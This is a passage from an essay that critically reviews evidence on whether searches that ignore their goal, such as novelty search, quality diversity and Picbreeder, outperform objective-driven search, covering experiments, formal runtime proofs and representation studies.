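A third experiment avoids both problems by comparing POET with a copy that never moved walkers between courses. Across three runs, the copy solved none of the hardest class of courses, while the full version solved some in every run. In each run of the full version, POET tested visiting walkers on a course roughly 19,000 times, and a visitor took over about half the time. This is good evidence that the transfers mattered. But every walker was always optimized for an objective, its score on its current course, and POET left open only which courses to pursue.

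### Splitting the objective

These programs all preserve variety through an explicit mechanism, such as a grid, an archive or a collection of courses. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tried to solve deceptive problems without one. They split the objective into many smaller scores and chose parents by lexicase selection, which never adds those scores up.

Each time it chooses a parent, lexicase selection shuffles the scores into a random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first score, then only those among them that do best on the second, and so on until one candidate remains or the scores run out. It breaks any remaining tie at random.

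Suppose a maze has three regions, and a robot is scored in each by how much closer it gets to the goal there. Robot 1 drives straight into a dead end and scores 5, 0 and 0. Robot 2 does the same less efficiently and scores 4, 0 and 0. Robot 3 backs away from the goal to get round a wall, then makes some progress in the third region, and scores −4, 0 and 3. On total score, robot 1 wins and robot 3 comes last. Under lexicase selection, robot 3 becomes the parent whenever the third region comes before the first in the shuffle, which happens half the time. Robot 1 becomes the parent the rest of the time, and robot 2 is never selected.

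Boldi and colleagues tested the method on a deceptive maze and on the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The tour is deceptive because a route that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. They split each score by area into 4, 16 or 64 parts, and ran each version ten times with the same number of evaluations as MAP-Elites. On the knight's tour, the versions with 16 and 64 parts found longer routes than MAP-Elites. In the maze, every split version reached the goal sooner than MAP-Elites, while the version with a single undivided score failed to reach it. The split versions also filled a MAP-Elites grid with better candidates than MAP-Elites did, even though they didn't use the grid to choose parents.

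One objection is that splitting a maze by region gives the program information about position, much the same knowledge that a designer of novelty search supplies. The researchers partly answered this by splitting the score by time instead, so that each part covered a stretch of the robot's run. This did about as well as splitting by region in the deceptive maze, but it explored less well when the task was to reach as many places as possible using little energy.

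MAP-Elites also had less information than lexicase selection in the deceptive maze. Its cells grouped robots by where they finished, and the total score depended only on that position, so robots in the same cell had nearly equal scores. Lexicase selection could use information about the whole route. The result is therefore fair evidence that splitting an objective can overcome deception, but weaker evidence that this is better than quality diversity in general.

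Lehman and Stanley ended their 2011 paper by advising readers to be willing to abandon their highest goals. Boldi and colleagues reply that "you must be willing to decompose them", and to work on the parts in a potentially random order. They split the score mechanically, by place or time, so nobody had to judge which parts were relevant, as one would with a subquestion tree.

### Which ingredient does the work?

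Novelty search does poorly on some other hard problems, which suggests that ignoring the goal isn't what makes it succeed. It solved only two of the nine beginner programming exercises that Jundt and Helmuth gave it. In each exercise, evolution has to produce a program that passes 100 or more tests. With so many outputs to vary, a program can be new in many useless ways, much like a robot outside the maze.

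Lexicase selection, which treats each test as a separate score, did far better. It also consistently beat the usual method, which adds up a program's errors before comparing it with others. Both methods ran the same tests, but under lexicase selection a program with a poor total could still become a parent if it excelled on a few of them. Earlier studies had found that this keeps populations more varied, which is probably much of the reason it works. The separate scores measure the goal more finely and also preserve variety by protecting unusual candidates, so the two effects are hard to distinguish here.

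Jundt and Helmuth also gave lexicase selection a novelty score for each test, based on how few other programs produced the same output. This made almost no difference over 300 generations, but over 1,000 generations the version with novelty solved significantly more problems. This suggests that novelty can help even when the objective is already split into many tests, if the search runs long enough to get stuck.

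The recent paper *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* compares several methods on six maze tasks, with ten runs each. Plain novelty search succeeded in 10 to 80 percent of runs, depending on the task, while MAP-Elites, using distance to the target as its performance measure, succeeded in 0 to 30 percent. The gap is more likely due to other differences in how the methods search than to novelty search ignoring the goal. Robots in the same MAP-Elites cell again finish at nearly the same distance from the target, so the goal could have had little influence, good or bad.

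The best method in that comparison runs novelty searches on two related mazes at once. It pushes each search away from areas that either has recently explored, and passes candidates between them, adjusting how often it does so according to how useful earlier transfers have been. It succeeded in 90 percent of runs on one task and in every run on the other five. For simulated hopping and walking robots, the researchers brought the goal back by scoring each candidate as

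*w* × performance + (1 − *w*) × novelty

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that the program adjusts as it goes. With this mixed score, their method improved fastest on three of the four robot tasks.

The controlled comparisons suggest that searches do better when they keep varied candidates and let them compete in new settings. When POET stopped transferring walkers between environments, it no longer solved the hardest ones, and MAP-Elites did better than separate searches with the same targets. Both comparisons kept the goal. They support the weak claim that varied stepping stones help a search get past deceptive objectives, but they give little reason to think that a search must stop measuring progress to keep those stepping stones.

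## Is novelty itself an objective? What formal analysis shows

The experiments don't make clear how much of novelty search's success comes from the designer's description of behaviour, or whether a program that rewards novelty still has an objective. Both questions are easier to examine in problems small enough to analyse exactly.

### A deceptive problem on ten bits

In a simple example, a ten-bit string scores one point for each zero, except that ten ones score 11. Ten ones is therefore the best of the 1,024 possible strings. Ten zeros comes second with 10 points, although it differs from the best string in every position.

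A hill-climbing program tries all ten single-bit changes, makes the one that gives the highest score, and repeats until no change helps. From any string with two or more zeros, it keeps turning ones into zeros until it gets stuck at ten zeros. It finds the winner from only 11 of the 1,024 possible starting strings, which are the winner itself and the ten strings with a single zero.

Now suppose a novelty search describes each string by its number of ones, which gives 11 possible behaviours. It starts at ten zeros, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, and always works from the string whose count is newest. When that string has *i* ones, a flip adds another with probability (10 − *i*)/10, so the next step up takes 10/(10 − *i*) attempts on average. The whole climb takes

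10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29 mutations.

If the program instead picks at random among the counts it has already found, as MAP-Elites does with its cells, the average rises to about 222 attempts, still well below the 512 or so needed to try the strings in random order without repeats.

The advantage disappears if behaviour is defined as the whole string and the program treats every untried string as equally new. There are then 1,024 behaviours, and the novelty measure does not favour strings with more ones. Measuring novelty by the number of differing bits would help, but only because the winning string happens to differ from the starting string in every bit.

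Counting ones is also a fragile choice. Suppose we swap the meanings of 0 and 1 in five of the ten positions. The climbing program still succeeds from just 11 starts, but the winner and the string that scores 10 now both have five ones. There are 252 strings with five ones, and once a novelty search has found one of them, the other 251 are no longer novel by this measure.

The behaviour characterisation already contained the useful knowledge, because the designer's choice to count ones put the winner at the end of a short path. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues more generally that the exploration, diversity and final reward in novelty search all depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

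Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give an example of a bad choice of behaviour description. If a maze robot's behaviour is defined as the direction it faces at the end, a robot that spins on the spot can produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze. According to *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), the main difficulty in designing one version of MAP-Elites is finding a success condition, a performance measure and a behaviour description that work together. This normally takes an expert, so the researchers had their system sample many options instead.

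### An archive that spreads out

Lehman and Stanley presented novelty search as a search without an objective. R. Paul Wiegand, a computer scientist, disputes this. In *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search* (2020) and a follow-up, *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (2021), Wiegand argues that people see no objective because they look at individual candidates, when it is the archive that improves during the search. A candidate enters the archive only if the area around it is sparse, so the archive tends to spread across the space without crowding any part of it.

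Wiegand borrows three definitions from the theory of nearest-neighbour methods:

- An ε-cover is a set that leaves no large gaps: every point in the space is less than ε from some member.
- An ε-packing is a set without crowding: any two members are more than 2ε apart.
- An ε-net is an ε-cover that is also an (ε/2)-packing, so its members are more than ε apart.

On a line from 0 to 10, for example, the points 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 form an ε-net for ε = 1.5. Every point on the line is within 1 of a member, and neighbouring members are 2 apart. Wiegand claims that novelty search drives its archive towards a set of this kind.

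The 2020 study used a simplified program that drew its parents directly from the archive. For the 2021 experiment, Wiegand added a separate breeding population, as most novelty searches have. Each candidate was a list of five numbers with no upper or lower limit, and mutation added a small random amount to each number. A child entered the archive if its average distance to its three nearest neighbours there was above 0.45. Wiegand tried seven population sizes and a version without a population, running each 50 times for 500 generations.

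Wiegand counted a search as converged once its measure of packing had overtaken its measure of cover and the cover had stopped improving. At that point the program was still adding candidates, but mostly between existing ones. All seven versions with a population converged within 500 generations. The version without a population took longer, perhaps because a small population can drift away from the edge of the archive, where the unexplored space is.

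One problem with the experiment is that Wiegand measured distances between the lists of numbers themselves (in genotype space), whereas novelty search normally compares behaviours. Wiegand considers this unimportant for deciding whether an objective exists, which is fair. But many different genotypes may behave alike, so we can't use the experiment to determine how soon a search runs out of new behaviours.

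The packing measure is harder to defend. Packing is defined by the smallest distance between any two members of the archive, which can only shrink or stay the same as members are added. But Wiegand describes the estimate as half the *largest* distance, which can only grow or stay the same. If that is what the program computed, the rising curve shows the archive getting wider and doesn't measure how efficiently it is packed, so the crossing of the two curves isn't good evidence of convergence towards an ε-net.

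The cover measure is puzzling too. Wiegand says that it samples a box extending 50 units either way in each dimension, yet plots the results on a scale that ends near 1.25. With eight children per generation, 500 generations could add at most 4,000 members, far too few to come within about 1.25 units of every part of such a box. Perhaps Wiegand rescaled the values or used a smaller box.

The entry rule doesn't prevent crowding either. A candidate 0.05 from one member and 0.7 from two others has an average distance of about 0.48, so it gets in despite its very close neighbour. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, note that averaging over several neighbours can violate the packing requirement in this way.

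Wiegand's general argument is persuasive and doesn't depend on these measurements. Novelty search does optimise how well its archive covers a space that the designer chose. It has no objective in the sense that matters for deception, which is a measure of closeness to the stated goal. But covering a space can also lead a search away from the goal, as when robots in the maze without outer walls kept finding new places in the empty space outside.

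A space also gets harder to cover as the number of dimensions grows. Bowman and Grindrod built archives by adding randomly mutated candidates that were far enough from all the others. In six dimensions, the balls around those candidates filled about 0.5 percent of the available volume, compared with 3.9 percent for a regular grid and 37 percent for the best packing. Novelty search can therefore cover a large space only if the behaviours a candidate can produce occupy a small part of it. This probably helps explain why the 400-number description of the maze robots did no harm.

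### Is it just random sampling?

If the archive ends up evenly spread, novelty search may amount to picking behaviours at random. *Novelty search* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) proposed that in the long run the method behaves like uniform sampling of the behaviour space. Similarly, *BR-NS* (2021) found that the archive of an ordinary novelty search in a deceptive maze settled into an even spread of final positions.

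Sampling behaviours evenly differs greatly from sampling candidates evenly. A random ten-bit string has ten ones once in 1,024 draws, and about two thirds of random strings have between four and six ones. A program that could draw evenly from the 11 possible numbers of ones would pick ten once in 11 draws, about 93 times as often. But a program can't draw a behaviour directly. It has to find a string that produces the behaviour, which is most of the work in a real search.

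Bowman and Grindrod object that a search with an archive should do better than uniform random search, because the archive records where it has been. They are discussing samples of parameters and Doncieux and colleagues are discussing behaviours, but the objection applies to both. Finding a particular one of the 11 counts by drawing at random takes 11 draws on average, or 6 if no count is drawn twice.

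Experiments by Doncieux and colleagues in 2020 suggest that novelty search also differs from random sampling of behaviours in the kind of candidates it produces. The researchers ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on an artificial function, the hard maze and a robot arm that pushes a ball. They then made 1,000 or 5,000 mutants of each candidate and measured how much of the behaviour space the mutants reached and how evenly. The mutants spread widely, even after the search had reached the limits of the space. A random sample of behaviours could look just as even without containing candidates whose mutants spread this widely. Such candidates would be useful if the task later changed.

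Novelty search also doesn't guarantee even coverage. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) built a space where all possible behaviours lie on a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Without an archive, novelty search covered the whole spiral only when the researchers measured distance along the curve and chose mutations that moved equally easily in both directions. With straight-line distance, it mostly stayed near the outer turns.

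A large archive corrected this without anyone having to find the right distance measure. As the outer turns filled up, the inner ones became relatively novel again and the search went back to them. The archive helped on the spiral by causing this return, although researchers often say that an archive stops a search from revisiting old ground. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 members were too small, and reliable coverage took more than 1,000.

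### What mathematicians have proved about quality diversity

Theorists have proved more about quality diversity than about novelty search, mainly because MAP-Elites has a fixed set of cells. They usually ask how the expected number of evaluations grows with the size of the problem, *n*. An algorithm that needs a polynomial number of evaluations, such as *n*², remains usable on much larger problems than one that needs an exponential number, such as 2ⁿ.

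*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies MAP-Elites on strings of *n* bits, with one cell for each number of ones. Bossek and Sudholt prove that MAP-Elites fills every cell in expected time at most a constant times *n*² log *n*, whatever the scoring rule. The reasoning is similar to that for the figure of 222. On average, the program picks the right cell at least once in about *n* tries, and the waiting times for a useful mutation add up to about *n* log *n*. When the score depends only on the number of ones, as in the ten-bit problem, filling every cell also finds the best string.

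By comparison, an algorithm that keeps only the best string it has found and flips each bit with probability 1/*n* can get stuck at ten zeros in the ten-bit problem. It can then escape only by flipping all ten bits at once, which has a one in ten billion chance on each try.

Bossek and Sudholt note that swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 in selected positions invalidates the proof, and that filling a cell doesn't guarantee finding the best string in it. They also proved that widening the cells can increase the time exponentially with cell width, since a mutation must change many bits at once to leave a wide cell. Kistemaker and Whiteson had seen a similar effect with coarse grids.

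Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that selects only for the goal. Both had the same population size, number of starting candidates and mutation rule. The goal-only algorithm differed only in having no cells, so a new candidate replaced the worst member of the whole population if it was better. They proved results for two kinds of problem.

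One problem is choosing a limited number of items when each addition brings diminishing returns, as when placing sensors whose ranges overlap. The cells group solutions by the number of items chosen. MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible value, about 63 percent, in expected polynomial time. On at least one instance, the goal-only algorithm needs exponential expected time to reach about half of the best possible value. The theorem also gives a weaker guarantee for problems where returns diminish only approximately.

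The other is set cover, the problem of choosing sets that together contain all *m* elements with the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites finds a solution with at most ln *m* + 1 times the minimum weight in expected polynomial time. On some instances, the goal-only algorithm needs exponential expected time to get below 2^(*m*+1)/*m* times the minimum. With ten elements, the two ratios are about 3.3 and 205.

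These theorems support the weak claim. The best solution with three items can lead to a good solution with four, even if a population selected only for high scores would have dropped the three-item solution. But MAP-Elites still uses the goal, so the theorems don't show that ignoring the goal helps. They also compare MAP-Elites with just one goal-only algorithm, on particular instances. A simple greedy method that pursues the goal at every step, repeatedly adding whichever item helps most for its cost, has long been known to have essentially the same guarantees on both kinds of problem.

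In the other proofs, too, the cells match a known way of building up the solution, so the stepping stones these problems needed were known in advance. Qian and colleagues describe earlier work on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. With carefully designed cells, MAP-Elites imitates dynamic programming, a standard method that solves small subproblems and combines the answers. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) studies the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where every part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path.

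### Would a planner seek novelty anyway?

Another objection is that the experiments compared novelty search only with short-sighted methods. Someone who thinks ahead might try unfamiliar things because they want to reach a goal.

In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Vendrov asked whether Lehman and Stanley's argument undermines instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Vendrov suggested that if Lehman and Stanley are right, novelty-seeking processes will reliably outcompete agents that keep stable goals and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These axioms are conditions for consistent preferences, and an agent that meets them acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

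The main reply probably came from Abram Demski (abramdemski), because its writer claims a distinction between optimisation by search and optimisation by agents that closely matches his 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*. The writer argues that consistent agents can seek novelty too, because information helps them reach their goals. On this view, Lehman and Stanley's fitness-based programs lost to novelty search because they were built only to raise their current score, with no way to plan what to find out. The writer drew this conclusion from the abstract of Lehman and Stanley's chapter, but it fits the experiments, in which fitness-based search never gave up a higher score now for a better chance later.

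Suppose such a planner has found ten zeros in the ten-bit problem and estimates a 5 percent chance that some other number of ones earns a prize of 1,000 points. Each test deducts one point. Exploring the counts takes at most about 29 tests on average, so the expected prize of 50 points exceeds the expected deduction. At a 2 percent chance, the expected prize is only 20 points and the planner should stop. If the prize could be any one of the 1,024 strings, finding it would take about 512 tests, and a committed search would be worth starting only if the planner thought a prize more likely than not.

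The reply also argues that convincing proof of novelty search's superiority would simply persuade a consistent agent to use it. Vendrov answered that if the other processes really are superior, evolution won't preserve an agent that tries to harness them, and added that successful organisms, from bacteria to humans, don't have perfectly consistent preferences.

Vendrov's stronger point is about limited computation. Vendrov accepted that Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each test by weighing what it might reveal, should win with unlimited computing power, but asked why evolution would favour explicit planners when computation is scarce. The respondent did not claim that it would, and suggested keeping the Bayesian ideal as a standard while searching for fast rules that come close to it. Vendrov agreed that Lehman and Stanley hadn't tested programs that could plan their searches, but wondered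 whether a novelty-driven search for better ways to seek novelty might still beat such programs.

The two positions are compatible. Calculating the value of every possible test can take longer than running some of them, so rewarding novelty may be a quick rule of thumb for a planner with little time. A planner also needs some idea of where surprises might be, which is the same kind of knowledge a designer puts into a behaviour characterisation. But the reply weakens the case for the strong claim, since people can plan. A scientist who wants to cure a disease can study an odd result on the chance that it will help, and the simulations included nothing like this.

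### Noise that always looks new

A planner also has a reason to ignore some new things. A television showing static produces a new picture every moment, so a program that rewards novelty may keep watching it. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, describe this "noisy TV" problem as a weakness of optimising for novelty alone. Stanley and Lehman themselves observe that most possible images are meaningless static and that good ones are rare.

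Suppose the ten-bit program also recorded the results of 20 coin tosses as part of each string's behaviour. It would then have about 11.5 million possible behaviours instead of 11, and testing the same string twice would almost always seem to produce a new one. The maze experiments avoided this problem because the designers recorded only positions, but someone exploring an unfamiliar problem may not know which measurements are noise.

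Momennejad and Raileanu credit Hughes and colleagues with one remedy, which is to reward learnability as well as novelty. Static is new but nobody can learn to predict it, while a new way of walking has a pattern that an observer can learn. Momennejad and Raileanu also describe "epiplexity", a recently proposed measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Neither test measures whether a pattern is worth learning, since a telephone directory is learnable too. Some systems therefore add a learned judgement of what is interesting.

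## Picbreeder: images found without a goal and the attempt to find them again

On Picbreeder, the website that Stanley credits with inspiring *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, users chose which images to breed without being given a target. Between 2008 and about 2016 they bred thousands of images, including a recognisable skull, butterfly and car. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley gave the same software some of these images as targets, and it failed to reproduce the more complex ones. Later work has shown that other methods can reproduce the same kind of target, so this failure may not be direct evidence that having a goal gets in the way.

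### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder showed a visitor 15 images at a time. The visitor picked one or more as parents, and the program mutated and sometimes combined them to make the next 15. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and others could branch from it by starting a new session with its offspring. Most sessions were short. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 11 generations and a maximum of 765.

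A small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, draws each image. It takes a pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and distance from the centre, and returns a brightness. The program repeats this for every pixel. Each node in the network applies a simple function, such as a sine wave, which produces repeating patterns, or a bell curve, which produces symmetry. A bell curve centred on zero gives the same value for *x* = −0.5 as for *x* = 0.5. If the rest of the network gets its horizontal information only from that node, the left half of the image mirrors the right, and a single mutation can change both halves together.

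NEAT, the method that evolved the maze robots, also evolved these networks. They started with one hidden node and five connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight.

Although Picbreeder had no overall goal, its users sometimes had their own. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) note that people could form goals during a session, and that long lines of descent often passed through many users with different motives. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who sees an egg mutate into a teapot and can then start pursuing teapots. Picbreeder is therefore better evidence about searching with freely changing goals than about searching with none.

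### The Skull's ancestors

The image known as the Skull appeared after 74 generations, counting all the sessions in its ancestry. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) describe earlier images in its line as resembling a crescent, a donut and a dish. A program that scored images by their resemblance to a skull would probably have discarded them.

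Kumar and colleagues report that left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and that a face with eyes and a mouth emerged before anything resembling a skull. Resemblance to a skull would therefore have been a poor guide early on, but it may have been a good one near the end, since a face looks much more like a skull than a dish does.

One user evolved another image, the Eye, in just 12 generations, and for about the first seven it looked nothing like an eye. Such ancestries are easy to find by working backwards from a success, and histories of invention have the same problem. They don't show whether someone aiming for the image would have failed.

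### Six pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's software with an automatic score in place of the user. They made 20 attempts at each of six greyscale targets, with a population of 150 instead of 15 and a limit of 30,000 generations. One attempt could therefore produce 4.5 million images, compared with 1,110 from 74 generations of 15 images.

The score compared the brightness of each pixel in a 128-by-128 image, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, with the same features of the target. If a feature had the value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, its error was

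1 − *e*^(−5 × |*c* − *t*|)

With *E* as the average error over all features, the candidate's fitness was 1 − *E*². A fitness above 0.75 counted as success.

| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
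| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

The successful runs also produced larger networks than the originals. Networks for the Simple image averaged 19.5 functions and 23.4 connections, compared with 6 and 5 in the original. Those for the Crescent averaged 20.3 and 26.4, compared with 7 and 7. The network from the one successful Eye run had 18 functions and 24 connections, compared with 10 and 16.

Woolley and Stanley argue that the objective caused this bloat. It rewards any small addition that makes part of the image look more like the target, so the network grows into a patchwork instead of finding an efficient way to draw the whole. But in the runs they illustrate, the final networks had 16 to 25 functions for both the Simple image and the Skull. The Skull networks had 22 to 29 connections, about half the original's 57. The networks were too large for the easy image and too small for the hard one, which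 suggests that the search settings also influenced their size.

### Did the goal cause the failure?

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of image similarity would make the targets even harder to find again, because it would more heavily penalise ancestors that look unlike the target. They point to the one run that rediscovered the Eye. Its intermediate images looked like the target, and it took about 400 times as many generations as the original user had.

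The reply is right about the Skull's actual ancestors, since no measure of likeness to a skull should favour a dish. But it rests on the assumption that a search has to follow roughly the users' route, and it doesn't justify the particular formula. Suppose features run from 0 to 1. An image with half its features exactly right and the other half as wrong as possible has a fitness of 0.75, while an image that misses every feature by 0.2 has a fitness of 0.60. The formula therefore rewards getting some features exactly right over getting the whole image roughly right, a tendency that Woolley and Stanley attribute to objectives in general. The more common mean squared error would rank these two images the other way round.

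The description of the threshold is also slightly inconsistent. It equates the threshold with an average error of 5.75 percent, which fits the formula only if *E* is not squared. With the square, a uniform error of about 14 percent would pass. The patchwork scores better under the formula in either case.

The results for the Simple image don't fit the stepping-stone explanation well either. The image came from a random first generation, so it had no ancestors for the score to reject, yet six of the 20 runs failed to reproduce it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring and let evolution adjust only the five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in a median of 135 generations. At least for this target, much of the difficulty came from searching for a network structure as well as its weights. The score may still have been deceptive, by rewarding additions that helped at first but got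 in the way later.

Another problem is that the researchers chose the targets after Picbreeder's users had found them. The experiment compares 20 attempts to produce the Skull with a site where users produced it once, without aiming for it, among thousands of other images. A fair comparison would restart Picbreeder 20 times and count how often its users bred the same Skull. The count would almost certainly be zero, since Woolley and Stanley themselves call re-evolving it from scratch virtually impossible, even for a person.

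Suppose, for illustration, that the networks could draw a million different recognisable images, and that each restart of the site turned up 5,000 of them at random. Every restart would look successful, but the chance of finding any one image chosen in advance would be 0.5%.

Woolley and Stanley anticipate this objection. They suggest that the real result is the steady supply of interesting images, including a car, a dolphin, a penguin and many others besides the Skull. They add that natural evolution has never produced the same organism twice in separate lineages either: "Once, after all, is enough for nature." This is a good answer for someone who wants a varied collection, but it implies that browsing freely is no way to get a specific image such as a skull.

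The experiment also replaced human selectors with a formula, so it did not isolate the effect of having a goal. Picbreeder's users could recognise a face in a few smudges, appreciate symmetry and guess which image might lead somewhere, while the formula could only compare pixels. A cleaner test would keep the selector the same and vary only the goal, for example by asking some people to breed a particular image and others to breed whatever they liked. The nearest evidence is that users who arrived with a specific aim often found the site frustrating, while newcomers without one often bred something appealing within 10 to 30 generations, frequently by starting from other people's images. However, breeding something appealing is much easier than breeding a particular picture.

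### Other ways of aiming at the same pictures

Woolley's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, concluded that such images are "only found effectively when they are not the objective". *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, a conference paper from the same year, says more cautiously that the result hints at missed opportunities when objective-based search is used alone. Later experiments support the more cautious claim.

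In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the task of recreating Picbreeder images. They found that quality diversity, which still aimed at a known image, far outperformed objective-based search. According to *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023), the objective-based search used a single similarity score, and few studies have compared quality diversity with searches that pursue several objectives at once. So the experiment is good evidence for keeping variety, but it doesn't rule out that a better-designed objective could do as well.

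Kumar and colleagues tried to reproduce the Skull more directly, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. At every step, gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error and adjusts them all slightly, whereas a search by random mutation changes the network first and then tests whether the score improved.

The researchers first converted the evolved Skull network into a layered one, in which every node receives input from all the nodes in the previous layer. Extra nodes carried values unchanged through layers that the original's connections had skipped, so the converted network drew exactly the same picture. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to minimise the mean squared error on a 256-by-256 version of the Skull. The resulting image looked effectively identical to the original.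 The procedure also worked for the Butterfly and an apple.

When the researchers kept the Skull's original, sparser wiring, all three attempts got stuck. Whether gradient descent could reach the same target therefore depended on the network. The layered network did get some help from the earlier search, because it inherited its size and mixture of functions from the evolved Skull. But Kumar and colleagues obtained similar results with standard networks that used only one simple function, so that inheritance doesn't explain the success.

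This refutes the claim that a search can't reach these images by aiming at them. The failed 2011 attempt tested only one combination of NEAT, a network encoding and a similarity score. Gaier and colleagues' finding that variety helps when evolution has to match such images still supports the weak claim. There is little support for the strong claim, because the 2011 failure depended on the method as well as on having a goal.

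Even so, copying the Skull is very different from discovering it. Woolley and Stanley's program and gradient descent could both compare every pixel with the finished picture. Someone trying to breed the first skull would have had only a general idea of what to look for, just as a researcher seeking a cure has no copy of it to measure against. Neither experiment tested whether a search guided by such an idea would have found the Skull.

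### The same picture from a different network

Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent can reproduce the Skull, but they argue that the resulting network is worse internally, with what they call a "fractured entangled representation". In a fractured network, separate pieces do what one shared piece could do. In an entangled network, parts that should be independent interfere with one another. The ideal is the opposite, a "unified factored representation", in which each regularity appears once and separate features have separate controls.

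Suppose one network draws a left eye and a right eye with unrelated groups of nodes, while another draws one eye and mirrors it. Their images can be identical, but making the eyes larger takes two coordinated changes in the first network and only one in the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper that takes up the hypothesis, describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention, meaning that they produce the same image until someone changes something inside them.

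The internal structure of a CPPN is easy to inspect because each node's output across all the pixels is an image. In the evolved Skull, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different nodes correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides become symmetric only in the final layer, and the nodes before it produce unrelated patterns.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing some weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, and most changes leave a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changes distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. For the figures, the researchers chose representative examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, and published the complete set.

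Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly as the original but had its features spread across many nodes. They recombined the nodes' outputs with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns in data. This made the trained Skull look slightly more organised, though still far less so than the original. Changing random combinations of weights, instead of single weights, also left the evolved images orderly and distorted the trained ones.

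The difference between these networks seems real, but its cause is less clear. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. Picbreeder's users found symmetry before a face, so later images inherited that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized for the whole Skull at once, with no earlier stage in which symmetry had to be learned first.

Another difference between Picbreeder and gradient descent could explain the result. At every generation, Picbreeder's users judged mutated copies. A network whose weights could change without ruining the picture was more likely to have attractive offspring, and so to leave descendants. Huizinga and colleagues found that images with useful, orderly variation tended to have better descendants. Varying a network's weights therefore tests for a robustness that Picbreeder selected for indirectly and that gradient descent training never rewarded. An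 evolutionary search with a fixed goal might favour this robustness too.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the lack of a goal matters more than NEAT, citing the bloated networks from 2011 that NEAT produced when evolving networks toward a target. This evidence is weak because size is only an indirect sign of fracture, and the networks in that experiment came out at about the same size for very different targets. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that NEAT's role is not well understood. They call their work a position paper, and its main comparison covers three images.

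### AI agents in the users' place

In 2026, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder so that vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, chose the images. Their standard setup used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent picked a published image or started from scratch, selected parents for 20 generations, and published one result. They ran every experiment for 2,000 sessions and repeated it six times.

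*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Sakana AI's summary of research it took part in, says that the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But they did have a broad goal, since their instructions told them to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects.

The agents found recognisable things, but they tended to return to the same ones, such as foxes and the tops of soda cans. On a measure of how much the images varied in appearance, the standard setup scored 0.614, barely above the 0.612 from random choices and well below the 0.681 from people. Giving the agents a pool of 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665. It also made the images' descriptions as varied as those of the human collection, although between 10 and 20 percent of the images were noisy patterns that people would struggle to interpret. Removing a fixed target was therefore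 not enough to reproduce what Picbreeder's users had done, and the choice of what to pursue also mattered.

The humans and the agents both eventually bred a car. The human line started with a face and passed through an eye and a frog, while the agents' line started with an abstract bird and passed through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The agents' path shows that stepping stones can resemble, or at least suggest, the eventual result, but one pair of examples isn't enough to tell which kind of route is more common.

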